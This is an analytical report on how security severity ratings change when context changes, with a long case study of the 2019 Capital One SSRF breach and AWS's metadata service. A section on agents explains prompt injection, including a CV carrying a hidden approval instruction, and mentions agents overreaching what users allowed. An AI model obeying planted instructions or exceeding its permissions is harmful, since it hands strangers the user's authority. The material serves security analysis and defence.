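# Forecasting Which Harmless Software Features and AI Behaviours Become Dangerous When Agents Are Added

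## How flaws get severity ratings, and why the ratings can change

Software companies and their customers rate security flaws by severity, mainly to decide which to repair first. The rating depends partly on the flaw and partly on what the flawed program can reach. For example, some servers will fetch any web address an outsider gives them, a flaw known as server-side request forgery (SSRF). This is a small problem on an isolated machine, where there is little nearby worth fetching, but the same faulty code on a cloud machine may let the outsider fetch login credentials from an internal address.

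A known flaw, feature or behaviour is re-rated when people change their judgement of how serious it is, although it has not itself changed. The newest reason for re-rating is the AI agent, a language model that takes actions through tools, such as reading files, browsing, sending messages or running code, with little or no approval at each step. Agents can now use features that did no harm when only a person could use them, and some of these features will turn out to be dangerous. Past re-ratings are the obvious evidence on whether anyone can predict which ones, but interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of who assigns ratings and on what grounds.

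*Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it, meaning that an attacker reads something secret, alters something or stops something working. A CVE is the public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, with one record for each, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. A bug class is a family of flaws with the same underlying mistake, such as SSRF or cross-site scripting, in which a website lets a stranger's text run as code in a visitor's browser. A CVE ties a vulnerability to specific versions of code, so CVEs are poorly suited to recording dangers that arise only when two products are used together.

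### What goes into a CVSS score

The number beside a CVE usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS and published its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

An analyst first works out the base score by answering eleven questions about the flaw. One is whether an attacker can reach it from anywhere on the internet, only from a neighbouring network, only from the machine itself, or only by touching the hardware. Four are about what the attack needs: whether the attacker must get around defences, whether particular conditions must hold (such as winning a race between two processes), what account privileges the attacker needs, if any, and whether another person must take some action. The other six are about harm, with three covering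 the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the flawed system and three covering the same losses in any other system the damage spreads to.

The number assigned to each set of answers comes more from expert opinion than from measurement. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts which groups were more severe, and ranked the groups with Elo, the method used for ranking chess players. Five committee members then marked where each severity band should begin, and the designers averaged their choices. Georgiev's *Scoring Vulnerabilities using CVSS* (2025) lists the bands as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and up). This process does not estimate how likely an attack is, and FIRST tells users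 not to judge risk from the base score alone.

The environmental score adjusts the rating for a particular installation. Whoever runs the software can replace the base answers with ones that fit their own network, and can also set how much secrecy, accuracy and uptime matter for the machine. A screen showing the cafeteria menu, for example, needs little of any of them. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, which the standard's special interest group published in January 2026, describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker with no account take complete control of a network device. Its base score is 9.3, which is critical. If the device is behind a firewall, so that the attacker must already be on a neighbouring network, the score falls to 8.7. If people can reach the device only from its own console, it falls to 8.6.

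Those drops are modest for what sounds like a large difference in exposure, though either one moves the flaw from critical to high. The score for a real flaw in the MySQL database, CVE-2013-0375, falls even less when a firewall shields it, from 5.1 to 4.9. Scores for flaws in software libraries can change much more. FIRST asks analysts to score a library flaw on a reasonable worst case, for example that programs pass the library unchecked images from the internet. But the same flaw scores 0 in a product that contains the library and never calls the faulty function. If the product's makers later add a feature that calls the function, the 0 is out of date even though the library hasn't changed.

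Most of the worked examples lower the score, since the environmental metrics exist mainly to give credit for defences, but the rules also let analysts raise it. FIRST describes a function that normally needs high privileges, installed on a network where people get administrator rights without logging in. The analyst may then change the privileges required from "high" to "none", which increases the score.

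Little of this reaches the public, however. Vendors and public databases typically publish only the base score and leave the rest to customers, who have to generate the environmental data themselves. The CVSS SIG calls environmental scoring without threat data "rare". The specification treats the base score's inputs as constant over time, but the newer guide ties the "reasonable" worst case to how people typically deploy a product, which changes. Once most users have moved a product to the cloud, or connected an agent to it, the reasonable worst case has changed too, but the published score stays the same until someone rescores the flaw.

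Analysts must also count only the harm they are confident an attacker can achieve. Suppose a web server reveals its administrator's password to a stranger. FIRST counts only the loss of the secret, because the analyst does not know whether the stranger has anywhere to use the password. If the attacker is already a user of that machine and can log back in as administrator, all three kinds of harm count in full. The rule is sensible, because without it analysts would rate every leak as catastrophic. But it makes the rating of a leaked credential depend on what the analyst knows about where the credential works.

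### Vendor labels and bounty rules

Many vendors use their own severity labels. Microsoft, for example, rates its security fixes as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Some suppliers do not produce CVSS assessments at all, including, according to the CVSS SIG, the makers of the data-transfer tool Curl and of the Debian and Ubuntu operating systems. The SIG also cautions against treating a supplier's urgency label as a measure of severity. A supplier may mark a flaw as low priority only because the product is no longer supported, and the flaw can still be serious for anyone running it.

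Raters who use the same scheme can also disagree. The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 12/31/2025* compares two assessments of CVE-2022-34321 under an older version of CVSS. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software, recorded no harm to integrity and a little to availability. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, recorded a little harm to integrity and none to availability. A small difference between two published scores is therefore weak evidence that anything changed in the world.

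Companies also pay outside researchers to report flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. Many companies run these through platforms such as HackerOne, whose *CVSS 3.0* warns that its ratings can differ greatly from those of FIRST's calculator because it combines the base score with the environmental score of the asset. For features, though, the wording of the bounty rules often matters more than any score. A company may list a kind of report as "out of scope", which means it will not pay for it, or close a report as "intended behaviour", which means the product did what its designers wanted. In practice, either answer works as a rating of about zero. That rating may be right on the day the company gives it and still depend on an unstated assumption about what else the product connects to.

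Definitions of a vulnerability differ on whether intended behaviour can count. *Vulnerability*, from the vulnerability database VulDB, requires that someone be able to use a product in a way contrary to its purpose, which seems to exclude a feature that works as intended. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, which has the same wording as the NVD's definition, is broader. It accepts that the fix may be to change a specification or remove a function entirely, which makes sense only if a product can follow its specification exactly and still be vulnerable.

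### The confused deputy

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, says that vulnerabilities can arise as late as deployment, when the programmers may have already finished their work. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of such a case. It describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

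Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could store statistics there, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records with the debugging output.

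Hardy finds no mistake in the code. Letting customers choose an output file was useful, and the programmers could not have told the compiler to refuse that directory, because the directory's name did not exist when they wrote the code. He concludes that the code was correct and "became wrong" when the company added the permission. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right repair was not clear.

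The problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from both the customer and the company, and could not specify which applied to which file. A confused deputy is a program tricked, as the compiler was, into using its authority for someone who lacks it. (A server with an SSRF flaw is another example, since it lets an outsider use its position inside the network.) Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a design built on capabilities, in which a single object both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing file without having the right to use it.

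### Why agents fit the pattern

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in material a model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. This is the indirect form of the attack, because the candidate had no access to the system and only wrote something it would later process.

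SQL injection, the older bug class in the title, lets text from a web form run as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by using the database engine's features for keeping commands and data separate. Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and documents as one stretch of text and predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to give its instructions priority, or mark which parts of the text are data. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but argues that they will probably never fix the problem completely, so developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do.

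An agent asked to sort a user's email may also have tools to open their files and send messages in their name. The agent acts with the user's permissions, but anyone who has the user's address can send an email. If the agent follows an instruction planted in one of those emails, a stranger can use permissions that nobody gave them. Tymshare's customer had to find a program with the wrong permission and learn the name of a file, while this stranger only has to write something the agent will read.

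When the recruitment model falls for the trick, a weak candidate gets an interview. An agent with tools can do more harm. David C puts the impact at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, so each new tool can raise the severity of a weakness that was in the model from the start. CVSS was not designed for this, and several groups have since published scoring systems for agents. The post quotes one design rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule is close in spirit to Hardy's capabilities, but it makes an assistant less useful because the agent can lose its tools whenever it opens a stranger's email.

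Some attacks on agents don't use classic prompt injection. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the compromise of one coding agent didn't, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved. Overreach, where an agent does more than its user asked or allowed in order to complete its task, can happen without an attacker.

### Questions for every case

Right after telling the story of the compiler, Hardy asks how anyone could foresee such problems. One way to look for an answer is to ask the same two questions about each past case. The first is what people tolerated and why. People's reason often includes the condition that kept the flaw harmless, such as "nothing valuable is in reach", and therefore shows what change would make it dangerous. The second is what someone then added, which may have come from a different company that had never heard of the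 old flaw.

The next question is who warned of the danger, and whether they did so before the harm or after. A warning that appeared only afterwards cannot show that the danger was predictable. Another question is when the rating changed and which rating it was, because a CVSS score, a vendor's label and a line in the bounty rules can change separately, and some may never change. The last question is whether the fix repaired the old flaw, limited the new component or broke the connection between them.

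## Server-side request forgery and the Capital One breach

The 2019 breach at Capital One, a large American bank, is a good first case because it is documented in court filings, a regulator's findings and statements from both companies involved. The central flaw, SSRF, and the service that made it so damaging were both already old.

### How SSRF works

Many web applications fetch web addresses for their users. When someone pastes a link into a chat program, the program's server often visits the page to collect a title and picture for the preview. A site that lets people import documents from web addresses has to download them. A proxy's purpose is to pass requests from one machine to another. In all these cases, an outsider may choose the address, but the company's own server makes the request.

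*Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a textbook chapter, illustrates the problem with a site where users upload documents. A user gives the site an address that leads to a store of credentials inside the company's network. The server fetches the file without checking which machine the address belongs to, and saves it in the user's account, where the user can download it. A firewall would stop the user from contacting that machine directly, but the server is behind the firewall.

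Administrators often leave internal services without passwords because outsiders cannot connect to them. The chapter's example is an internal database of security and configuration data with authentication turned off. If an internal service requires a login, the server may supply its own credentials automatically. In both cases, the server is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

Before cloud hosting, SSRF often gave an attacker little more than a view of internal machines, such as which addresses answered and what an unprotected administration page displayed. Every company's network was different, so the attacker also had to work out what was there. Cloud hosting added a valuable target at the same internal address on a great many machines. Some SSRF flaws were serious even without the cloud. The chapter's other main example is CVE-2021-26855, a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail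 server that a state-sponsored group exploited, where the damage came from Exchange's own internal services.

### How credentials came to be in the metadata service

A company that rents cloud machines may start hundreds of them from one template. Each copy needs to look up details such as its own name and network address. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), it gets them by sending a request to an internal address called the metadata service.

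The first version of this service answered any such request. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, wrote in a post quoted in TechTarget's *Capital One hack highlights SSRF concerns for AWS*, "There is no authentication and no authorization to access the service." A machine that has just started has no password or key to prove its identity, so Amazon trusted any request that came from the machine. This carried little risk while the service held only routine facts.

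Programs on a cloud machine often use other AWS services, such as S3, which stores files in folders called buckets. They need credentials to do this. In *IAM roles for EC2 instances*, Samuelsson described the difficulty from Amazon's side. Customers had to deliver secret keys safely to every machine, which was hard with large fleets that grew and shrank, and they had to remember to replace the keys regularly.

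AWS (2012) announced its solution on 11 June. A customer could now create a role, which is a named set of permissions, and assign it to a machine at launch. The metadata service then gave the machine temporary credentials with those permissions. AWS replaced the credentials several times a day, and programs built with Amazon's toolkit picked up the new ones automatically.

This was an improvement on the usual practice. Some programmers had been writing permanent keys into their source code, and AWS later advised them to find and remove these keys because they probably did not know where copies had ended up. But roles also meant that a service with no authentication was giving out credentials. Sumo Logic's *Pragmatic AWS Principle of Least Privilege with IAM* pointed out this weakness in a note dated the day after the announcement. Replacing the credentials often was only a partial defence,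 since anyone who could still reach the service could request the new ones.

### The breach

On 29 July 2019 FBI agents arrested Paige Thompson, a Seattle engineer, on suspicion of downloading nearly 30 gigabytes of Capital One's credit application data, Krebs on Security (2019) reported. In *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how Thompson used a script to scan millions of public addresses associated with AWS for vulnerable systems. Thompson had once worked for Amazon, which led to speculation about inside access, but she ran the scan more than two years after leaving, and any outsider could have done the same.

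Capital One's weak point was ModSecurity, an open-source web application firewall, which is a program that sits in front of a website and filters out hostile requests. An unnamed source with direct knowledge of the investigation told Krebs on Security that the bank had misconfigured the firewall so that an outsider could make it relay requests to the metadata service. The service returned temporary credentials for the firewall's role, which had permission to list the files in any of the bank's buckets and read them.

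A firewall has little use for such wide access, and the bank's logs suggest that this one never used it. Martini (2019) set out the FBI's evidence from those logs in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*. The firewall's role did not list buckets in ordinary business. It opened one of the stolen files only once between 1 January and 20 July 2019, on the day of the theft.

Martini dates the first attempt to 12 March. On 22 March someone used the role to list the buckets several times and then copy data, including credit card application files. Another listing followed on 21 April. A file with that day's timestamp, later found on the code-sharing site GitHub, contained the steps of the intrusion and a list of more than 700 folders or buckets. The connections came through a commercial privacy service and Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The Ninth Circuit says the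 stolen credentials let Thompson log in directly to customers' cloud environments, so she no longer had to go through the firewall.

Capital One discovered the copying nearly four months after it began. On 17 July a stranger emailed the bank's address for vulnerability reports to say that some of its data appeared to be on GitHub. The file's web address contained Thompson's full name. According to the Ninth Circuit, Thompson had sent links to the data, along with threats to distribute it, to Kat Valentine, a cybersecurity professional, in June, and Valentine reported the breach to the bank.

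Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach* reports that the company's count included about 140,000 Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Martini gives slightly lower figures, also from the bank, of 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank accounts, and the Ninth Circuit puts the number of Americans affected at 98 million. The bank had encrypted some of the data or replaced it with stand-in values, but names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories were readable. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Capital One later said the government believed it had recovered the data and had found no evidence of fraud or sharing.

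Capital One was the best-known of many victims. The Ninth Circuit found that Thompson had obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30. She also used some customers' accounts to mine cryptocurrency, leaving the customers to pay for the computing power.

### Penalties and the criminal case

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million on 6 August 2020. The OCC (2020) said the bank had failed to set up effective risk assessment before moving significant operations to the public cloud, and then to correct the deficiencies in time. Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) dates the move to around 2015, about three years after Amazon introduced roles. Fox Rothschild's *Capital One fined $80M for shoddy public cloud security* (2020) lists the design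 of certain network security controls among the other failings.

The regulator fined the bank for poorly assessing risk before it moved to the cloud. Such an assessment is a natural time to re-rate old flaws such as SSRF, but even a competent one might have missed a single firewall whose role was too broad.

The OCC's order called the bank's practices "part of a pattern of misconduct", according to RegReport's *Capital One hit with $80 million civil money penalty over 2019 data breach* (2020). The $80 million penalty was the first significant one against a bank over a data breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), and the Federal Reserve issued its own order against the parent company. Chase's *OCC ends 2020 Capital One consent order* reported that the OCC ended its consent order in 2022, when it judged that the bank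 had made enough progress. Customers' lawsuits cost Capital One another $190 million, according to Thomson of The Register.

Prosecutors first charged Thompson with one count of computer fraud and later widened the case to cover other victims. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes a scheme to find AWS customers with misconfigured web application firewalls, take their role credentials and copy whatever data those roles could read. In June 2022 a jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse.

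Federal sentencing guidelines suggested 168 to 210 months in prison, and the government asked for 84. That October, Judge Robert Lasnik instead sentenced Thompson to time served (about 100 days) and five years of probation. The government appealed. On 17 March 2025 the Ninth Circuit threw out the sentence two to one, holding that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history and too little to deterrence. The majority also rejected Thompson's suggestion that the crimes had done some good by pushing companies to improve their security, since Thompson could have reported the flaws without stealing anything.

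The case went back to Lasnik, who imposed essentially the same sentence in November 2025. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* lists the terms as time served, five years of supervised release with three of them in home confinement, and 250 hours of community service. Lasnik also kept the order to pay $40.7 million in restitution.

### Confirmed facts and early inference

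Outsiders first inferred much of the technical account. In the complaint, Martini wrote that a firewall misconfiguration had let commands reach and run on a server, and that the first command obtained the credentials of the firewall's role. He mentioned neither SSRF nor the metadata service. Johnson proposed both on his personal blog within days, arguing that "every indication" pointed to SSRF. A former Capital One security employee told TechTarget that the theory made sense, and several other experts agreed, but they were reasoning from the complaint and from how AWS works.

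Krebs's source then gave the same account from inside the investigation. On 13 August Stephen Schmidt, the head of security at AWS, confirmed part of it in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. According to SecurityWeek, he wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor" but accepted that an SSRF attack had followed the firewall error. This is good evidence that SSRF was involved, since Amazon had little reason to volunteer it. The evidence that the metadata service was involved is less direct. It consists mainly of Krebs's source and the fact that AWS designed the service to supply role credentials.

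Accounts still differ on which machine made the forged request. In Krebs's version, the firewall relayed it to the metadata service. In the 2026 textbook chapter, the attacker passed through the firewall to a second server, which made the request. The stolen credentials belonged to the firewall's role, which fits Krebs's version better. According to the chapter, people often call such an attack an open reverse proxy attack when a proxy or firewall forwards the request, but the distinction is often arbitrary.

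### The dispute over the cause

Amazon blamed Capital One for the breach, telling Krebs on Security that "the intrusion was caused by a misconfiguration of a web application firewall" and that Amazon's underlying infrastructure was not at fault. Scott Piper, an AWS security consultant, explained the likely reasoning to TechTarget. Amazon secures the cloud, and customers must secure whatever they install on it. The metadata service can be abused only when something the customer installed has a flaw, so under this strict division the customer is responsible for protecting it.

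By October Amazon had a stronger argument. A spokesperson said that SSRF was "just one of many subsequent steps", and that the attacker could have used other methods given the access already gained, according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*. Whether this is right depends on what the firewall error allowed. If Thompson could run programs on the server, a stricter metadata service would have made little difference, because she could have asked for the credentials in whatever form it required. Martini's reference to commands "executed by that server" could mean this. But if the firewall only relayed her requests, the SSRF was itself how she gained access. The second reading seems more likely, because someone who can already run programs on a server has little need to trick it into sending requests.

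Critics did not deny the firewall error, but they thought Amazon had let such errors do far too much damage. Johnson argued that SSRF was common, well known and hard to prevent, and that AWS had no built-in protection against it. ModSecurity's default rules did not detect it either. Johnson and others wanted the metadata service to require a special header, an extra labelled line in the request, as Google's already did. A server fetching a link for a stranger would not normally include that header, so the metadata service would refuse the request.

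Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren took up the argument in October 2019, in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They wrote, as quoted by CGNET, that Google had included mandatory protections since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, quotes their claim that Amazon "knew, or should have known" of the danger. They based that claim partly on warnings researchers had given before the breach. The commission confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment on a possible investigation.

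The experts disagreed about how easy the change would be. Piper thought it should be trivial for Amazon. Erik Peterson, the founder of the cloud company CloudZero, supported the header but expected it to break dozens or even hundreds of existing programs that used the metadata service. Requiring a header also stops only some SSRF attacks. Some proxies forward the sender's headers, including any required one, and Capital One's firewall may have done this. Google's rule would have made the attack harder but might not have stopped Thompson.

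Compliance Alliance's *More US Lawmakers Questioning Capital One, Amazon* describes an August letter in which Wyden had made a different argument. He suggested that if several organisations make similar mistakes, someone should ask whether the technology ought to be safer. Schmidt replied that Amazon knew of no other noteworthy SSRF compromises among its customers, which left open that there had been some. The court later counted at least 200 organisations with stolen credentials, which considerably strengthens Wyden's point. One customer's mistake is little evidence of a problem with the platform, but a design that lets one person with a scanner steal credentials from hundreds of customers deserves part of the blame.

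### Which change would have broken the chain

The theft needed a misconfigured firewall that relayed Thompson's request, a metadata service that answered it with credentials, and a role that allowed those credentials to read the bank's files. Without the firewall's relay, she could not have reached the metadata service from outside. If the service had refused the relayed request, she would not have obtained the credentials, and if the role had been narrower, they would not have given her access to anything valuable.

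For Capital One, the narrower role was the most dependable fix, because it would have protected the files even if Thompson had controlled the whole server. Peterson argued to TechTarget that firewalls and applications will always have flaws, so companies should limit what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. The Ninth Circuit notes that Thompson downloaded data where the credentials permitted it, and far fewer organisations lost data than lost credentials. Narrow roles may have protected some of those that lost only credentials, although others may have had nothing she wanted.

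Narrow roles are hard to maintain. The former Capital One employee said that the bank had a team for managing AWS permissions. When permissions were too tight, the team received many requests for help, so people tended to grant more than necessary. The bank had also built Cloud Custodian, a tool that could detect excessive permissions, but it did not prevent the breach.

The smallest repair would have been to correct the configuration of Capital One's firewall, but that would not have protected Thompson's other victims. Each of them had to correct its own firewall and narrow its own roles. Only Amazon could change the metadata service for all of them, and it released a redesigned version after the breach.

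## Who warned about SSRF in the cloud, and when the ratings caught up

Several people say they warned about the metadata service long before the Capital One breach. Scott Piper, an AWS consultant, told TechTarget that speakers had discussed the weakness at security conferences since 2014 and that people had repeatedly asked Amazon to fix it. The original talks and posts survive, so readers can check what people predicted and when, rather than rely on claims made after the breach.

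### What the warnings predicted

*Pivoting in Amazon Clouds* (Riancho, 2014), a paper for the Black Hat security conference, gave a clear early account of SSRF, though without using that name. Riancho, who spoke at the conference on 6 August, according to InfoconDB, showed that an outsider could read an AWS machine's metadata through a web application that would fetch any address. The role's credentials found there worked from any computer on the internet. The metadata could also include the machine's startup script, which often contained keys to the company's private source code. His warning may be older, since Pfeiffer (2013), in *DeepSec 2013 Talk*, announced a talk of the same title in October 2013.

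Erik Peterson, then at the application security company Veracode, argued more broadly in *Bringing a Machete to the Amazon* (Peterson, 2014) that moving old applications to AWS unchanged was unsafe, because some low-priority vulnerabilities became critical there. He listed four kinds, with SSRF first, and gave metadata as the reason. He presented the talk at a conference in Denver in September 2014 and at Black Hat Europe that October. The list had grown to six by the RSA Conference on 22 April 2015, where he wrote in *Defending the Cloud from the Full Stack Hack* (Peterson, 2015) that "'mostly harmless' software vulnerabilities might now be deadly".

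Much of this came true at Capital One. Peterson's slides traced an attack in which the attacker used SSRF to read the metadata, found credentials there, and eventually used them to get a copy of the database. He expected thieves to download customers' data and mine bitcoin at the victim's expense, and Thompson did much the same. Another item on Peterson's list, the "unintended proxy or intermediary", describes the bank's firewall well. The talk is hard to score as a forecast, though, because Peterson gave no date, probability or estimate of how many companies were exposed. He also named six kinds of flaw, which gave him a good chance of being right about at least one.

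Colin Percival, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system, distrusted the same service for a different reason. In *EC2's most dangerous feature*, Percival (2016) objected that any program on a machine could fetch the role's credentials, even one confined to an empty directory under an account with almost no privileges. Operating systems have long controlled which programs may open which files, but few control which programs may send web requests. Percival wanted Amazon to deliver the credentials as files, so that ordinary file permissions would protect them. He also complained that many roles were far too broad. For example, Amazon's ready-made policy for one of its management tools let a machine read or write any file in the customer's S3 storage.

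Ten years later Percival (2026), in *20 Years on AWS and Never Not My Job*, wrote that the breach had exploited "the precise risk I had described". This slightly overstates the match. In 2016 Percival correctly identified the unprotected credentials and the broad roles, but he was worried about programs already running on the machine and did not describe an outsider tricking a server into sending the request.

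Amazon also received private warnings. Peterson told TechTarget that he had recommended a header requirement to members of the AWS team after his 2015 talk, "but nothing ever happened". Michael Wardrop, a security engineer at Netflix, said in a tweet he later deleted that Netflix had asked AWS to require a special header, as Google's cloud did, but had not received "a satisfactory response". Both men spoke after the breach, so better evidence is an August 2018 email that Senator Wyden's office released with the letter to the Federal Trade Commission. According to BloombergQuint's *Senators Ask FTC to Probe Amazon Actions in Capital One Breach*, the email appeared to alert Amazon to the SSRF problem, and Amazon promised in reply to look into it. Thompson first tried to breach Capital One seven months later.

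### Why the warnings did not produce a fix

Piper's explanation was Amazon's strict division of responsibility between itself and its customers. Those who gave the warnings partly agreed with that division. Peterson told his Denver audience that there was "nothing wrong with any of this" as long as they knew about the metadata and protected it. At RSA, too, he advised customers to turn on logging within a week, look within three months for flaws that expose metadata, and rethink the threat model within six. Riancho said that only Amazon could move the credentials to a safer channel, but he described this as something that "would be nice". He still recommended roles as safer than permanent keys in source code.

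Another obstacle was how much software depended on the old design. Percival predicted in 2016 that even if someone at AWS decided to fix the problem that day, customers would live with it "for years to come". In 2008 he had seen Amazon keep an outdated version of Xen, the software that ran its virtual machines, because an upgrade would have broken customers' existing machine images. That decision held up his own project for more than two years, but he still thought it was the obvious choice.

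But Amazon could start without breaking anything by offering a stricter service alongside the old one, and it did so about four months after Capital One announced the breach.

There had also been no large public loss before 2019. Peterson could cite a case at Prezi, a presentation software company, but Prezi had described it in March 2014 as "a tale of responsible disclosure". Even after the breach, Schmidt acknowledged in his reply to Wyden only that there might have been "small numbers of these that haven't been escalated to us", according to CIO Dive.

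The lack of known losses was weak evidence of safety, because victims were unlikely to notice an attack. AWS could log what someone did with stolen credentials, but Peterson told TechTarget that the activity would not look surprising and that many customers read their logs only after an incident. Even Capital One learned of its breach from an outsider. Still, the lack of a public disaster probably explains most of the delay, since it is the only one of these conditions that changed in 2019. Amazon's view of responsibility and the amount of old software were the same after the breach.

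### What the redesign changed

AWS released the second version of the metadata service in November 2019. A program using this version must first request a token from the service, a temporary secret that works only from that machine and for at most six hours. The program must include the token in every request for metadata or credentials.

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains why requiring a token stops most attacks. A program must request the token with a PUT, a type of web request that normally stores data. A server fetching a link for a user usually sends a GET, the type a browser uses to load a page. Many SSRF flaws let an outsider choose the address but not the type of request, so the outsider can't get a token. AWS also examined web application firewalls, the kind of program that failed at Capital One, and found that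 the vast majority of misconfigured ones would not pass on a PUT.

The service also refuses to give a token to any request carrying a header that proxies usually add to identify the original sender. It limits how far its reply can travel, so that the network discards the reply if the machine tries to forward it. This protects machines misconfigured to relay traffic.

AWS argued that this was better than the fixed header critics had asked for, because it had found many SSRF flaws that let attackers add their own headers. The company had an obvious interest in presenting its late fix as the best one, but the argument is sound. An attacker who can add headers could simply look up a fixed one, but would have to make a PUT request to get a secret token.

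Percival discussed the plans with an Amazon engineer two weeks before the release. He considers the new version useful but calls it "just a mitigation of one particular exploit path". His 2016 complaint still applies, because any program already running on the machine can request a token.

The larger weakness was that AWS left the old version on by default and called it "fully secure" in the announcement. Attackers could keep using the old version on any machine whose owner had not turned it off. The useful measure of adoption is therefore the share of machines that enforce version 2 by refusing requests made the old way.

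That share was low for years. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that monitors cloud systems, found that as many as 93% of machines did not enforce version 2 in September 2022, nearly three years after its release. It put enforcement at 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that one in two machines enforced it and that older machines lagged behind.

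Changes to the defaults may explain much of this increase. Microsoft and Google enforce similar protections by default, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, while AWS customers historically had to set version 2 on each machine. AWS has since been making version 2 the default, but warns that machines from before mid-2024 may still accept version 1. Google Cloud describes a group it calls UNC2903 that targeted vulnerable web applications on machines running version 1.

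Newer attacks still target the metadata service. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that autonomous agents can now combine exposed metadata with other ordinary weaknesses, such as overly broad credentials, in intrusions that last several days. It also describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages and collects credentials from the metadata service and other places. Version 2 of the service offers little protection when such malware runs on the cloud machine itself.

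### SSRF enters the OWASP Top 10

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a widely used list of the ten most important risks to web applications. It chooses most of the risks from test results and the rest from a survey of practitioners. SSRF came first in the survey for the 2021 edition and entered the list in tenth place.

Test results alone would not have put SSRF in the OWASP Top 10. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) reports that 2.72% of tested applications had the flaw, which it calls relatively low. Testers had looked for SSRF more often than for most flaws, so a lack of testing does not explain the low figure. But OWASP rated SSRF above average for ease of exploitation and impact, and wrote that its severity was rising because of cloud services and more complex systems.

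The survey and the incidence data measure different things. Incidence counts how often a flaw occurs, regardless of how much harm it can do. When Amazon began supplying credentials through the metadata service in 2012, SSRF became more dangerous, but web applications had no more SSRF flaws than before. The incidence data alone therefore gave no reason to re-rate SSRF, then or later. Recognising the increased danger required knowing what the servers could reach, and practitioners who worked with cloud systems knew this.

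Practitioners' opinion moved before the incidence data did, but that does not make the survey a successful forecast. The list came out two years after the Capital One breach and seven years after Riancho's talk at Black Hat. Some of those who voted for SSRF may have been remembering the best-known cloud breach of the time.

In its 2025 edition, OWASP merged SSRF into Broken Access Control, the category at the top of the list. SSRF was no less serious than before, but OWASP had said in 2021 that it hoped to move small new entries into larger categories once they had received some attention. Broken Access Control also suits SSRF, which is a confused-deputy flaw. However, the merger makes the list less useful for tracking judgements about SSRF specifically.

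### One Jira flaw on six clouds

A scan by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how much the harm from a single SSRF flaw can depend on where the software runs. The flaw, CVE-2019-8451, was in Jira, a program that companies use to track their work. In August 2019, a month after news of the Capital One breach, researchers discovered that some versions of Jira would fetch any address for someone who had not logged in. Jira was supposed to check each address against an approved list, but a mistake in the code let people get around the check.

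Unit 42's *Server-Side Request Forgery Exposes Data of Technology, Industrial and Media Organizations* reports a search for Jira servers at the six cloud providers that hosted the most of them. The researchers found 7,002 that anyone could reach from the internet. Of these, 3,152 (45%) were still vulnerable although a patch was available, and 1,779 of the vulnerable servers, a quarter of all those found, leaked cloud metadata.

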